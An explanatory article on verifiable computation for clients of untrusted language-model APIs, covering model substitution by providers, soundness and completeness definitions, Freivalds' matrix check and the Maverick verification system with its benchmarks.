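# Completeness, soundness and abort when a client relies on an untrusted model server

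## A client, a server it cannot trust, and a computation it cannot repeat

Verifiable computation is a set of methods for checking work done by somebody else's computer. A client sends an input to a server, which runs a computation and returns the output with evidence that it is correct. Checking this evidence must take the client much less work than redoing the computation. If the method works, the client ends up with either the correct output or none, except for a tiny chance that it accepts a wrong one. Most papers call the client the verifier and the server the prover.

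Language models have given the subject a new use. A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the large ones need more hardware than most of their users own. So the user picks a model by name, sends a prompt to a company's API (a service that other programs can call over the internet), pays that model's price and gets text back. *API-TAIL* (2026), by researchers at the company TokenRhythm Technologies, considers a server that answers some fraction of requests with a cheaper model and bills for the expensive one. The user cannot detect the swap from any single response.

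There is some evidence that sellers substitute other models for the ones they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", resellers that offer well-known models without the owner's regional restrictions, and found 17 of them in use across 187 academic papers. It tested 24 endpoints from three of the resellers. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which compares an endpoint's replies to chosen questions with the replies of known models. On MedQA, a benchmark of medical questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's own API and about 37% through the shadow APIs. Fingerprint matching is probabilistic, so a failed test suggests substitution but does not prove it, and an unstable service could also lower a benchmark score. A customer who sees only the text cannot tell which explanation is correct.

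### How the returned text can be wrong

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, a proposal for proving individual API responses, lists ways for a provider to save money unseen. With two additions, deliberate changes to the text and plain accidents, the possibilities come to this:

- The server runs a smaller or older model, perhaps only when demand is high.
- It runs the right model with harsher quantization than advertised. Quantization means storing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, with fewer bits each, say 4 instead of 16. Skipping some of the network's layers has a similar appeal.
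- It truncates. The server may drop the early part of a long conversation before the model reads it, cut down the reasoning the model does before answering, or stop the answer short.
- It changes tokens after the model has produced them, or sends a stored answer to some similar earlier request.
- Nobody cheats, and a chip makes a mistake.

Chip errors can be as hard to detect as fraud. When a processor gives an incorrect result without triggering a hardware warning, engineers call it silent data corruption. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports on three million simulator-hours of injecting faults into the logic gates of a data-center GPU design to study the resulting errors. Such errors are a greater concern for large language models because they run across many GPUs.

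### What the usual remedies require

The obvious check is to run the model again. This requires hardware like the server's, the model's weights, the full context and the random seed. The seed is needed because a language model normally picks each token partly by chance. As Song points out, the client of a closed model never has the weights, the full context or the seed. The context may include system prompts that the provider keeps secret.

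Replication means sending the same request to several servers and comparing the answers. In their survey *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, Walfish and Blumberg object that this assumes the servers fail independently, whereas cloud machines often share the same hardware and software. When only one company holds the weights, there may be no second server to query.

Auditing, or checking a sample of the answers, can only work if wrong answers are reasonably common and the auditor can recognize one. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of its own quantized version, but accuracy stayed around 50%, which is chance. They also describe a server that recognizes well-known test questions and routes only those to the real model. The *API-TAIL* audit does better by measuring how surprising each response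 would be coming from the advertised model. When a server swapped 10% of its answers, 200 requests were enough to catch it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. In another setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the audit caught nothing. Even a successful audit of this kind shows only that the server swaps some answers, so the client still can't tell whether a particular answer came from the advertised model.

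Trusted hardware is a chip with a sealed-off area that signs a statement of what it ran. The client must trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, and believe that nobody has found a way to spy on or tamper with the sealed area.

A proof requires less of the client, which needs to know which program was supposed to run, the input (or a short fingerprint of it) and the claimed output. The client doesn't need a theory of how servers fail because, in Walfish and Blumberg's words, "either the proof would check or it wouldn't". The check doesn't distinguish a quantized model from a faulty chip, since each yields something other than the specified computation. The extra work falls mainly on the server, which has to produce the proof as well as the answer, and for a long time the amount of work was impractically large.

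### Where the idea came from

In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (1985), Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced the interactive proof, in which a verifier with limited computing time questions a prover with unlimited computing power. They contrasted proofs that can be "written down in a book", where the author has to answer every possible question in advance, with proofs that can be "explained in class", where the lecturer only has to answer the questions that come up. The verifier uses coin tosses to choose its questions, which leaves a very small chance that it accepts a false statement. László Babai proposed a closely related model the same year.

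An all-powerful prover is useful for studying what proofs can do in principle, but a real server has limited computing power. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017), the full version of a 2008 paper, therefore limits the work of both sides. The honest server runs in polynomial time, so its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. For computations that split well into parallel parts, the client's work is close to proportional to that length. One of the paper's examples is SETI@home, in which volunteers' home computers searched radio-telescope recordings for signs of extraterrestrial life. A malicious volunteer could have reported that a stretch of recording held nothing, and the project would have had to repeat the search to check.

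Rosario Gennaro, Craig Gentry and Bryan Parno formalized verifiable computation under that name in 2010. Their client is a weak device that has a server compute one function on many inputs. In *Non-Interactive Verifiable Computing*, a talk on this work, Parno explains that the client first does a one-time setup, which takes time that grows with the size of the whole computation. After that, the time needed to check each result depends on the length of the output.

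Working implementations took longer to arrive. According to Walfish and Blumberg, a direct implementation of one well-known family of proofs would have taken thousands of years to generate and check them. By the time of their 2015 survey, several groups had built working systems, some a trillion times faster than direct implementations, though still too slow for ordinary use.

### Mathematics and cryptography behind the checks

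A typical neural network layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, then applies a simple nonlinear function to each result, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. If the matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the product takes about 16.8 million multiplications, while the nonlinear step takes 4,096 small operations. A fast way to check matrix products therefore covers most of the network's computation, although the nonlinear steps still need their own check.

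The checks usually take place in a finite field, which is a finite set of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide by anything except zero. The standard example is the integers modulo a prime p, where one keeps only the remainder after dividing by p. The textbook *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2023) gives small examples. Modulo 17, 2·3² + 4 = 22 becomes 5. Modulo 5, 3·2 = 6 becomes 1, so dividing by 3 is the same as multiplying by 2, and 4/3 equals 3. Finite-field arithmetic never rounds, but real models run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds constantly. This mismatch causes a good deal of trouble later.

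Fields are useful here because a nonzero polynomial in one variable over a field has at most d roots, where d is its degree, or highest exponent. Two different polynomials of degree at most d therefore agree at no more than d points, since their difference is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d. If the field is much larger than d, the two polynomials will almost certainly differ at a randomly chosen point.

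This gives a quick way to compare long lists. We treat each list as the coefficients of a polynomial, pick a random point r in the field, and compare the polynomials' values at r. Modulo 11, the lists (2, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 0) become 2 + x + x² and 2 + x, which agree only at x = 0, so a random r reveals the difference with probability 10/11. For lists of a million entries and the prime 2^61 − 1, the chance of missing a difference is below one in two trillion, even if the lists differ in only one entry.

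The Schwartz–Zippel lemma extends this to polynomials in several variables, where the total degree is the largest sum of exponents in any one term. If a nonzero polynomial has total degree d, and each variable takes a random value from a set S of field elements, the result is zero with probability at most d/|S|, where |S| is the number of elements in S. For example, the polynomial x·y modulo 11 has total degree 2 and is zero at 21 of the 121 points, while the bound of 2/11 allows 22.

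Using more variables keeps a polynomial's degree low. A polynomial in one variable that passes through 2^20 given values (about a million) may need a degree of 2^20 − 1. With 20 variables, no variable needs an exponent above 1, and the total degree is at most 20. Many current proof systems depend on this lower degree.

The check fails if the server learns the random point r before it fixes its data, because it can then choose a wrong answer that agrees with the right one at r. The client therefore needs the server to fix its data before the client reveals r, and cryptographers use hash functions for this.

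A hash function turns data of any length into a short string, often 256 bits. With a good one, nobody can find two inputs that give the same string, or work back from the string to an unknown random input. If a server publishes the hash of a file today and produces a different file tomorrow, anyone who hashes the second file will see that the hashes don't match.

To check one piece of a large file this way, however, the client would have to hash the whole file. A Merkle tree avoids this. The server splits its data into blocks, hashes each block, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. To show later what a block contained, the server sends that block and the neighboring hash at each level, and the client uses them to recompute the root. For 1,024 blocks, the server sends ten 32-byte hashes, or 320 bytes, along with the block.

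The root is a commitment, a short value that fixes data so that the server cannot change them later without detection. A commitment can also hide the data. A bare hash hides easily guessed data poorly, because anyone can hash each guess and compare, so designers mix in a random string called a salt. Song uses a salted Merkle tree to commit to the intermediate values of a model's run before random choices determine which parts to check. A server can commit to its weights similarly. This holds the server to one set of weights, but the client still needs another way to confirm that they belong to the model it is paying for.

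None of these tools eliminates the chance of error. Designers include a security parameter, a number that sets sizes such as those of the field and the hashes, and require the chance of failure to be negligible, meaning that it falls faster than one over any polynomial in the parameter as the parameter grows. With a parameter of n, 2^-n is negligible but 1/n^10 is not, even though 1/n^10 is already tiny at n = 100. A deployed system needs specific numbers. Thaler mentions 2^-128 as suitable for cryptographic uses, while one of the settings in Song's design has a bound of 2^-40, about one in a trillion.

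Such a bound can be statistical or computational, depending on which servers it holds against. Statistical security holds even against a server with unlimited computing power. The polynomial comparison is statistically secure because, if the server has fixed its answer and r is random, no amount of calculation changes the number of points at which two polynomials agree. Computational security holds only against servers with realistic resources. A Merkle tree is computationally secure but not statistically secure, because different inputs with the same hash exist and an unlimited server could find them. Most people accept this weaker guarantee in practice, since a server able to break a standard hash function could do more harm in other ways than by supplying the wrong model.

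Lastly, a proof may reveal more than its maker wants. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, define a zero-knowledge proof as one that conveys nothing beyond the correctness of the claim. Suppose Alice has published the hash of a password and wants to show Bob that she knows the password. If she sent it to him, he could impersonate her. A zero-knowledge proof convinces him without giving him that ability. A proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier could have made up the whole conversation alone. In 1985 Goldwasser and colleagues compared this to a reporter who has no reason to phone a police officer if the reporter can already type out at home the conversation they would have.

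*Sable* (2026) describes a system that proves language-model inference (the running of a trained model) but lacks zero knowledge. For every column of weights, each proof reveals four symbols of the encoded column at each of 153 random places. Any half of the symbols is enough to reconstruct the column. For a column of 2^23 values, encoded as 2^24 symbols, about 19,000 proofs would reveal half, and a busy API could issue that many in a day. The system is therefore suitable only for models whose weights are already public.

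## Completeness, soundness and abort defined

Let f be the computation the client wants, for example one run of a particular language model with a fixed seed, and let x be the input. The client finishes by outputting f(x), some other value y, or ⊥, a symbol that stands for no answer. Outputting ⊥ is called an abort. The client aborts when a check fails, a message from the server is malformed, or the server stops responding.

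Two properties describe how good a protocol is:

- Completeness: if the server follows the protocol, then for every x, Pr[client outputs f(x)] ≥ 1 − c.
- Soundness: whatever the server does, for every x, Pr[client outputs a y with y ≠ f(x) and y ≠ ⊥] ≤ s.

The number c is the completeness error, or honest failure rate, and s is the soundness error. Suppose c is 1/1,000 and s is 2^-40. With an honest server, at most about one request in a thousand fails. If the client sends a million requests a day to a server that cheats on all of them, the client should expect to wait at least 3,000 years before it accepts a wrong output.

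| | Correct output | Wrong output | ⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest server | at least 1 − c | at most s | at most c |
| Any other server | no guarantee | at most s | no limit |

The bottom row has no guarantee of a correct output because a malicious server can switch itself off, and no check can then produce f(x). Papers usually state that they exclude this case. For example, *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* (Drean, Jepsen and colleagues, 2024) describes Argos, a system that uses trusted hardware to verify computations on encrypted data, and states that Argos does not protect against denial of service.

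### The Gennaro–Gentry–Parno definition

The 2010 definition by Gennaro, Gentry and Parno splits the work into four algorithms:

- KeyGen runs once. It takes f and a security parameter, and produces a public encoding of f for the server and a secret key for the client.
- ProbGen turns an input x into a public value, which the client sends, and a private value, which it keeps.
- Compute is the server's part. It turns the public value into an encoded output.
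- Verify uses the client's secrets to turn the encoded output into either a value y or ⊥.

The scheme is called correct if Verify returns f(x) when the client and server both follow the protocol. It is called secure if no malicious server can make Verify return a wrong value. ProbGen and Verify together must also take less time than computing f. Only KeyGen, the one-time setup, may take longer.

*Multi-Client Non-Interactive Verifiable Computation*, by Choi, Katz and colleagues, extends the scheme to several clients and explains how the original works. The client writes f as a circuit of logic gates and "garbles" it, which means encrypting the gates and giving every wire two random keys, one for 0 and one for 1. To ask for f(x), the client sends the keys that match the bits of x. The server evaluates the circuit and returns the key it gets for each output wire. If a returned key is neither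 of the client's two keys for that wire, the client outputs ⊥. Evaluating the circuit reveals only the output keys that encode f(x), so the server would have to guess a random key to flip an output bit.

A garbled circuit is safe for only one input. To reuse it, the client makes a new fully homomorphic encryption key for each request and encrypts the input keys with it. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data it cannot read.

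Choi and colleagues define soundness with a game. In the single-client version, the client runs the setup and gives the server the encoded function. The server then chooses any number of inputs and sees how the client encodes each one. Finally, it sends a response to the last input, x. The server wins if Verify returns something that is neither ⊥ nor f(x), and the scheme is sound if every efficient server has only a negligible chance of winning.

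### Who chooses what, and when

Both properties assume that the client follows the protocol, so neither protects a client program that skips a check because of a bug. Some papers consider a "semi-honest" server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn secrets from the messages it sees. Such a server never sends a false result on purpose, so soundness matters only for a malicious server, which may deviate from the protocol in any way.

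The words "for every x" make soundness a worst-case guarantee. Suppose a check catches every error except on one prompt. Its average detection rate over a benchmark of a million prompts would be nearly perfect, but its soundness error is 1, because a server can answer correctly until that prompt arrives and then return a wrong answer that the check accepts.

Non-adaptive soundness covers only inputs x that are fixed before the server sees the setup data, while adaptive soundness lets the server choose x afterward, as in the game above. The adaptive version is the relevant one for a chatbot because each new prompt contains the server's earlier answers, so the server can influence later inputs. It is also harder to prove. Choi and colleagues report that Bellare and others found a flaw in the original proof of adaptive soundness for the Gennaro–Gentry–Parno scheme. Choi and colleagues therefore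 assume that the garbled circuit has the property the proof needs, though they don't need this assumption if the inputs are fixed in advance.

Their game also prevents the server from learning whether the client accepted its earlier responses. If the server could find out, it might be able to break soundness by sending malformed responses and watching for aborts.

Soundness, too, can be statistical or computational. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026), a system for checking the matrix products in a language model, requires statistical soundness, while the game of Choi and colleagues defines computational soundness. Cryptographers call a proof system with only computational soundness an argument. Campanelli and Gennaro, in *Fine-Grained Secure Computation*, consider much weaker servers, which can run only circuits whose longest chain of gates grows with the logarithm of the input's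 length. This restriction lets them use weaker mathematical assumptions. It may be realistic for one of their intended uses, a hardware chip that proves its own correctness, but it doesn't apply to a company with a data center.

The probability in the soundness bound is taken over the client's coin tosses. For a fixed input and a fixed cheating strategy, it is the chance that the client fails to detect the cheating. In Merbaum and colleagues' definition, the server sees the matrix, the input and all the public setup data before it sends its result. The client tosses its coins for the check only after receiving that result, and the server must not be able to predict them.

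### Always abort, always accept

Completeness and soundness are each easy to achieve alone. A client that ignores the server and always outputs ⊥ never accepts a wrong output, so s = 0, but it also never gets an answer, so c = 1. A client that accepts whatever arrives, as an ordinary API customer does today, always accepts an honest server's output, so c = 0, but it also accepts any wrong output from a dishonest server, so s = 1.

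A client that accepts with probability p regardless of what it receives falls between the two, with s = p and c = 1 − p. In all of these cases s + c = 1, and the client learns nothing about the output. A meaningful check needs s + c below 1, so that an honest answer is more likely to be accepted than a false one. *Formulations and Constructions of Remote State Preparation with Verifiability, with Applications* (Zhang, 2025) writes the same requirement as s < c, because it defines c as the probability that the client accepts an honest server.

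Since the properties are independent, a test on honest runs is no evidence of soundness. Merbaum and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified check that they later repair. A server returns a list of m numbers that should be the product of a matrix and a vector. The client picks t positions at random and compares a random weighted sum of those entries with the correct value. Every honest result passes, but a server that alters one entry is caught only if the client picks that position. The soundness error is therefore at least 1 − t/m, which is about 99% for 4,096 entries and 40 positions.

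A developer could run this check on a million honest results without a single failure. Tests on false results may not reveal its weakness either. If the developer replaces the whole list with random numbers, the check misses the change only about once in two billion tries, assuming the 31-bit field that *Maverick* uses. The developer would find the weakness only by trying changes to very few entries. Soundness must hold for every false result, including those nobody thought to test, so establishing it takes a proof.

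The reverse mistake is possible too. A program with a bug that makes every proof fail will reject every forgery anyone tries on it.

### Wrong and accepted, or wrong given accepted

Soundness with s = 2^-40 means that the probability that the output is wrong *and* the client accepts it is at most 2^-40. It does not limit the probability that an output is wrong given that the client has accepted it. Suppose a server returns a wrong output on every request. The client will almost certainly abort each time, and the probability that it accepts any output in a million requests is below one in a million. But any output it did accept from this server would certainly be wrong.

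The difference depends on how often the server lies. If it cheats on a fraction p of requests and is honest on the rest, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong is at most

ps / (ps + (1 − p)(1 − c)).

With a weak check (s = 0.1, c = 0), at most about 1% of accepted outputs are wrong when the server cheats on 10% of requests. That figure rises to 47% when it cheats on 90% of requests, and to 100% when it cheats on all of them. With s = 2^-40, the distinction between s and the share of accepted outputs that are wrong rarely matters in practice. Even if only one request in a million gets an honest answer, fewer than one in a million accepted outputs will be wrong.

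No protocol can usefully bound the conditional probability, because the server chooses p. For any s above zero, a server that always lies and is sometimes accepted makes this probability 1. The published definitions use the joint probability because it has a bound that holds for every server. Zhang bounds the probability that the task fails and the client doesn't detect it. Merbaum and colleagues bound the probability that y differs from the true product and the check accepts.

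Before the client sends a request, its chance of ending up with a wrong output is at most s. After accepting an output, it needs an estimate of how often the server cheats to judge how likely that output is to be wrong. A long run of aborts is a reason to revise that estimate. If the client ignores the aborts and keeps retrying, each retry gives a cheating server another chance, of up to s, to get a wrong output accepted.

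### What papers mean by "correctness"

The table shows the different names four papers use for the two guarantees. One of the four, *Silent Guardians* (Li and Zhang, 2026), describes a way to run a decision tree on two servers, neither of which learns the client's data.

| | Honest server | Cheating server |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang | completeness or correctness | soundness or security |
| Choi and colleagues | correctness | soundness |
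| Li and Zhang | correctness | verifiability |
| Merbaum and colleagues | completeness | soundness |

In the middle two rows, "correctness" concerns honest runs only. For Li and Zhang, it means that the secret-sharing method underlying their protocol gives the right result if every party executes its algorithms correctly. Yet they also describe a client that wants to "verify the correctness" of a result from an untrusted server, where the word means the whole guarantee. Merbaum and colleagues likewise mention "correctness concerns" about third-party providers. It therefore helps to check whether a theorem called "correctness" assumes an honest server.

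Fully homomorphic encryption is "correct" in the sense that an honest computation decrypts to the expected result. This definition doesn't cover a dishonest server, and Drean and colleagues show what such a server can do. Suppose Alice encrypts her address book and sends it to a messaging service to find out which of her contacts use it. A malicious server can return the entire encrypted list without reading it. Alice decrypts it, wrongly concludes that her friend Bob uses the service, and writes to him there, which reveals his phone number to the company.

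Privacy is thus a separate property with its own definition. Choi and colleagues define it with another game, in which the server names two inputs, receives the encoding of one, and has to guess which it was. A protocol can also be sound without being private. For example, *Maverick* has a verification-only mode in which the server reads the prompt, as in an ordinary API.

Knowledge soundness is a stronger form of soundness. Many proofs concern a statement of the form "there is a witness", where the witness is some data that makes the statement true. Plain soundness means that no server can convince the client of a false statement. Knowledge soundness means that the prover must also know the witness (Bontekoe, Asghar and Turkmen, 2024, *Efficient Verifiable Differential Privacy with Input Authenticity*). The formal test uses an extractor, an algorithm that can produce the witness given complete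 access to the prover's internal state. The extractor is used only in the security proof, to show that a prover who succeeds must have had the witness.

Knowledge soundness matters when a server commits to its model weights. Suppose the server has published a 256-bit hash of its weights and now proves that there are weights with this hash that give output y on input x. A large model has billions of weights, so an enormous number of different weight files share any given hash, and some of them very probably give y, whatever y is. The statement is then true for almost any output, so plain soundness excludes almost nothing. With knowledge soundness, the server must have a file with the right hash that produces y. Finding a second file with the same hash is infeasible, so the server must have used the weights it committed to.

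### The ideal world

Another way cryptographers define security is to compare a protocol with a trusted party that takes x, computes f(x) and hands it to the client. The protocol is secure if using it is as good as having this trusted party. But a real server can always refuse to answer, so the ideal version has to allow for that. In the version that Li and Zhang use, called security with abort, the trusted party computes the result y and then waits for a command from the adversary. If the command is "abort", the client receives ⊥. Otherwise it receives y. The adversary cannot replace y with another value.

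To prove that a real protocol meets this standard, one shows that any attack on it corresponds to an attack in the ideal world. For every malicious server there must be a simulator, an algorithm that interacts only with the trusted party but produces results that nobody can tell apart from those of the real attack. Soundness follows because the client never outputs a wrong value in the ideal world. If it did so noticeably often in the real world, anyone could tell the two worlds apart by computing f(x) and comparing it with the client's output.

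Completeness does not follow from this test. A client that always aborts passes it against malicious servers, because the simulator can send "abort" every time and match the client perfectly. The guarantee for honest servers must therefore be stated separately.

The approach is more useful when "the right output" is hard to express as a simple comparison. Zhang studies protocols in which a client makes a server prepare a quantum state that only the client can describe. Because the server holds that state, the definition has to cover what the server knows about it as well as what the client receives. In the ideal version, the server supplies one bit. If the bit is 0, both sides get what they would get in an honest run. If it is 1, the client's flag is set to "fail" and all other outputs stay empty.

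A definition of this kind can also cover more cases than its proof does. Li and Zhang define security against an adversary "controlling the servers", but their proof considers only one corrupt server out of two. The client picks a secret number A and sends it to the servers in encrypted form. Each server returns a share of the answer v and a share of the product A·v. The client reconstructs both values and checks that the second is A times the first. To pass this check, a single server that shifts v would have to shift the product by A times as much, which it can't do without knowing A. They assume that the two servers don't collude, and leave protection against colluding servers to future work.

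## Checking a matrix product with a few random numbers

Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication, and there is a simple check for it that satisfies both definitions. Rūsiņš Freivalds, a Latvian computer scientist, published the check in 1977. Suppose A and B are matrices with n rows and n columns, and the server returns a matrix C that should equal their product AB. The client then does the following:

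1. It picks a list r of n random numbers from a finite field F.
2. It multiplies B by r, which gives a new list of n numbers, Br.
3. It multiplies A by that list, which gives A(Br).
4. It multiplies C by r, and accepts C if Cr equals A(Br).

The client never computes AB. Multiplying a matrix by a list takes n² multiplications, so the whole check takes 3n², while computing AB the usual way takes n³. For n = 4,096, that is about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion.

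An honest result always passes because (AB)r and A(Br) are equal for every r, so the honest failure rate c is zero.

### Why a false product fails

Take the integers modulo 101 as the field. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the server returns a C whose last entry is 51 instead of 50.

If the client picks r = (3, 5), then Br is (45, 61) and A(Br) is (167, 379), which becomes (66, 76) modulo 101. But Cr is (167, 384), which becomes (66, 81). The second entries differ, so the client rejects C.

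For any other choice r = (r₁, r₂), the difference between Cr and A(Br) is (0, r₂), because the only wrong entry is too large by 1 and gets multiplied by r₂. The false C passes only if r₂ = 0. That holds for 101 of the 10,201 possible lists, so the false C passes with probability 1/101.

The general proof works the same way. Let E = C − AB be the matrix of errors. C passes only if Er consists entirely of zeros. If C is wrong, some row (e₁, …, eₙ) of E has a nonzero entry eⱼ, and passing requires

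e₁r₁ + e₂r₂ + … + eₙrₙ = 0.

Once every random number except rⱼ is fixed, exactly one value of rⱼ solves the equation, because a field allows division by eⱼ. The client picks that value with probability 1/|F|, where |F| is the number of elements in the field. The other rows of E cannot make the check easier to pass. The soundness error is therefore at most 1/|F|, however many entries are wrong and however much computing power the server has.

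As with the comparison of polynomials, the server must fix its answer before it has r. A server that had r = (3, 5) in advance could replace the second row of the true product, (43, 50), with (48, 47). Both entries would be wrong, but the check would pass because 3·48 + 5·47 and 3·43 + 5·50 both equal 379. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026), which uses the check on products from an untrusted GPU, therefore fixes C before deriving the random numbers.

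The client also needs A and B themselves, and in a language model one of them holds the weights. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which describes proofs for randomly chosen parts of a model's run, notes that a commitment to secret weights is not enough, because the client cannot multiply a random list by weights it doesn't have. Freivalds' check, used directly, therefore suits models with public weights.

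If the client repeats the check k times, choosing a new random list independently each time, a false C passes every check with probability at most 1/|F|^k. Modulo 101, the bound after six repetitions is about one in 1.06 trillion, slightly above a target of 2^-40, so the client needs seven. In a field with about 2^31 elements, two repetitions are enough.

Honest results always pass this check, so repeating it does not cause any to be rejected. If each check wrongly rejected 1% of honest results, seven checks would together reject almost 7%.

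### Why generating text is harder to check

When a language model reads a prompt, it can process all the tokens together. Each weight matrix then multiplies a matrix with one column per token, and Freivalds' check saves a lot of work. But when the model generates a reply, each new token depends on the one before it, so the server has to multiply each weight matrix M by a single vector x, one token at a time.

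For a product y = Mx, the check saves the client no work. Since x has only one column, the random list r is a single number, and the client has to compute Mx anyway. Putting a random list on the left and comparing (rM)x with ry doesn't help either, because computing rM takes as many multiplications as computing Mx, about 16.8 million for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns.

The weights stay the same from one request to the next, however, so the client can compute rM in advance. Tramèr and Boneh (2018) applied this to image-recognition networks in *Slalom*. Their client was an enclave, a sealed-off area of an Intel processor, and their server was a much faster but untrusted GPU in the same machine. The enclave picked a secret r, computed rM once for each layer and stored the results. Checking a product then took one multiplication for each number in x and y, or 8,192 for the matrix above.

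The enclave itself computed the nonlinear steps, which made up about 1.5% of the computation in VGG16, one of the networks tested. Processing images this way was up to 20 times as fast as running all of VGG16 inside the enclave. Part of the gain came from memory, because the enclave's 128 MB could hold the 36 MB of stored lists but not the 550 MB of weights. With two checks per layer, the chance that a wrong result from a 50-layer network would pass was below one in 22 billion.

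The saving depends on using the same r many times, so the server must never learn it. Tramèr and Boneh show that the soundness error grows at most linearly with the number of checks that use the same r. Each client also has to choose its own r and process all the weights before using it, and has to process them all again for each new r.

### Spreading out a single error

*Maverick*, published by Merbaum and colleagues in September 2026, lets the client make a new random challenge with little computation. It starts with a sparse list e, in which all but t entries are zero, so the client needs only t rows of M to compute eM. This is the simplified check from the previous section, which a server can usually defeat by altering a single entry of y.

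The remedy is an error-correcting code, which turns a list of m numbers into a longer list of N numbers. If the code has relative distance δ, the encodings of any two different lists differ in at least a fraction δ of the N places. Comparing lists as polynomials already used such a code, the Reed–Solomon code, which encodes a list as its polynomial's values at every point of the field. In the earlier example modulo 11, changing one of the three entries changed 10 of the 11 values. An earlier paper, *Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory* (2023), also combined codes with Freivalds' check, but to use fewer random bits.

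The code must also be linear, which means that the encoding of a difference is the difference of the encodings. Then even if the error y − Mx has only one nonzero entry, its encoding has at least δN nonzero entries, and a random sample of positions is likely to include one of them.

Before any requests arrive, someone encodes every column of M. The result is a taller matrix Q with N rows, and Qx is the encoding of Mx. This step uses no secrets, so the server or anyone else can publish Q for all clients, and a client that doesn't trust the publisher can recompute it. To check a product, the client and server then do the following:

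1. The server sends y.
2. The client encodes y.
3. The client picks t of the N places at random, and a random nonzero coefficient for each.
4. The client adds up those t rows of Q, weighted by the coefficients, and multiplies the result by x. It accepts if this equals the sum of the same t entries of the encoded y, with the same weights.

There are two ways for a wrong y to pass. The client may pick only places where the encoded error is zero. At most a fraction 1 − δ of the places are like this, so t picks all land on them with probability at most (1 − δ)^t. Otherwise, the client hits at least one nonzero entry, but the weighted errors happen to add up to zero. If we fix every coefficient except one that multiplies a nonzero entry, at most one value of the remaining coefficient makes the sum zero, and the client chose it from |F| − 1 values. The soundness error of one repetition is therefore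 at most

(1 − δ)^t + 1/(|F| − 1).

*Maverick* uses a 31-bit field with 2,013,265,921 elements, so the second term is about 2^-30.9. A single repetition can't reach an error of 2^-40 however large t is, but two can. Merbaum and colleagues' rule for choosing t requires (1 − δ)^t to be at most 2^-41 here. For a code with δ = 0.2, this means 0.8^t ≤ 2^-41, so t must be at least 41/0.322, which rounds up to 128. Two repetitions with t = 128 have a combined error of about 2^-62, far below the target.

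The benchmarks of single products use a code with δ = 1/2 and only 31 places. The rule would give 41, but 31 is ample because two repetitions have an error of about 2^-60. The code first repeats each number eight times. It then shuffles the list, multiplies each entry by a random nonzero number and replaces the entries with running totals, and does these three steps a second time. This is fast, but an unlucky shuffle could produce a code with a smaller distance than intended. The probability of that adds to the soundness error. Repeating the check does not reduce this probability, but it shrinks as the lists get longer. Since the code is public, anyone can test it for weaknesses before using it.

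On one processor core, checking a product with a 16,384 × 16,384 matrix took 4 milliseconds, while computing it took 135. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, checking took 0.9 milliseconds and computing took 8.2. Checking saved no time for a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix. Preparing Q for the largest matrix took about two and a half minutes. The server only has to do the multiplication, whereas sum-check, a more general method, also requires it to produce a proof.

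### From one product to a whole reply

In *Maverick*'s verification-only mode, the client sends its prompt to the server, which runs the whole model and returns the output of every matrix product for each token. Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, has 257 of these products per token.

The client checks the matrix products in order. It looks up the input to the first product in a table of token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. It then uses the server's output for that product to compute the next nonlinear step itself, which gives the input to the second product. If every product passes its check, the final scores for the possible next tokens are correct. Finally, the client confirms that the server chose the token with the highest score. The design also allows random sampling if both sides agree on a seed in advance.

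The client and server both compute the nonlinear steps, and their results must match exactly, or honest replies will fail the check. This is difficult when one side has a laptop processor and the other a data-center GPU, since their math libraries may round an exponential differently. Merbaum and colleagues therefore build every nonlinear step from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots, always in the same order. The usual standard for floating-point arithmetic requires these five operations to give identical results on all conforming hardware.

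The matrix products take place in the finite field, so the weights and inputs must be whole numbers. *Maverick* rounds each weight to 8 bits and scales each input so that no sum can exceed the field's range and wrap around. After each product, the client converts the result back to floating point, which keeps the numbers from growing as they pass through the layers. On a standard set of Wikipedia text, this rounding changed the models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict each token, by at most 0.2%.

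For the prompt, the client can first use Freivalds' original idea. It takes a weighted sum of all the inputs to a given weight matrix, using secret random coefficients, and a sum of the outputs with the same coefficients. It then checks only that the matrix times the first sum equals the second. The client can also do this for the reply if it waits until the reply is complete to verify it.

### Measured speed

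Merbaum and colleagues tested two clients. One was a laptop with an 8-core processor, 30 GB of memory and no separate GPU. The other was a desktop with 16 GB of memory and a consumer GPU with another 16 GB. The servers were in data centers, with a connection of 1 gigabit per second and a round-trip time of about 10 milliseconds. The larger model, Llama 4, has 400 billion parameters and does not fit on either client.

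| | Laptop | Desktop with GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B run locally, 128 tokens | nearly an hour | about ten minutes |
| Qwen3-32B with *Maverick* | 8 tokens per second | 18 tokens per second |
| Llama 4 with *Maverick* | 7–15 tokens per second | 24–33 tokens per second |
| Client storage, Qwen3-32B | 1.65 GB | 31 GB for a copy of the weights |
| Client storage, Llama 4 | 3.3 GB | 39 GB |

These speeds include verification and are fast enough for a conversation. On the laptop, the speedup over running Qwen3-32B locally is more than 200-fold, partly because the model doesn't fit in memory and a local run has to read some of it from disk for every token. A computer with more memory would gain less.

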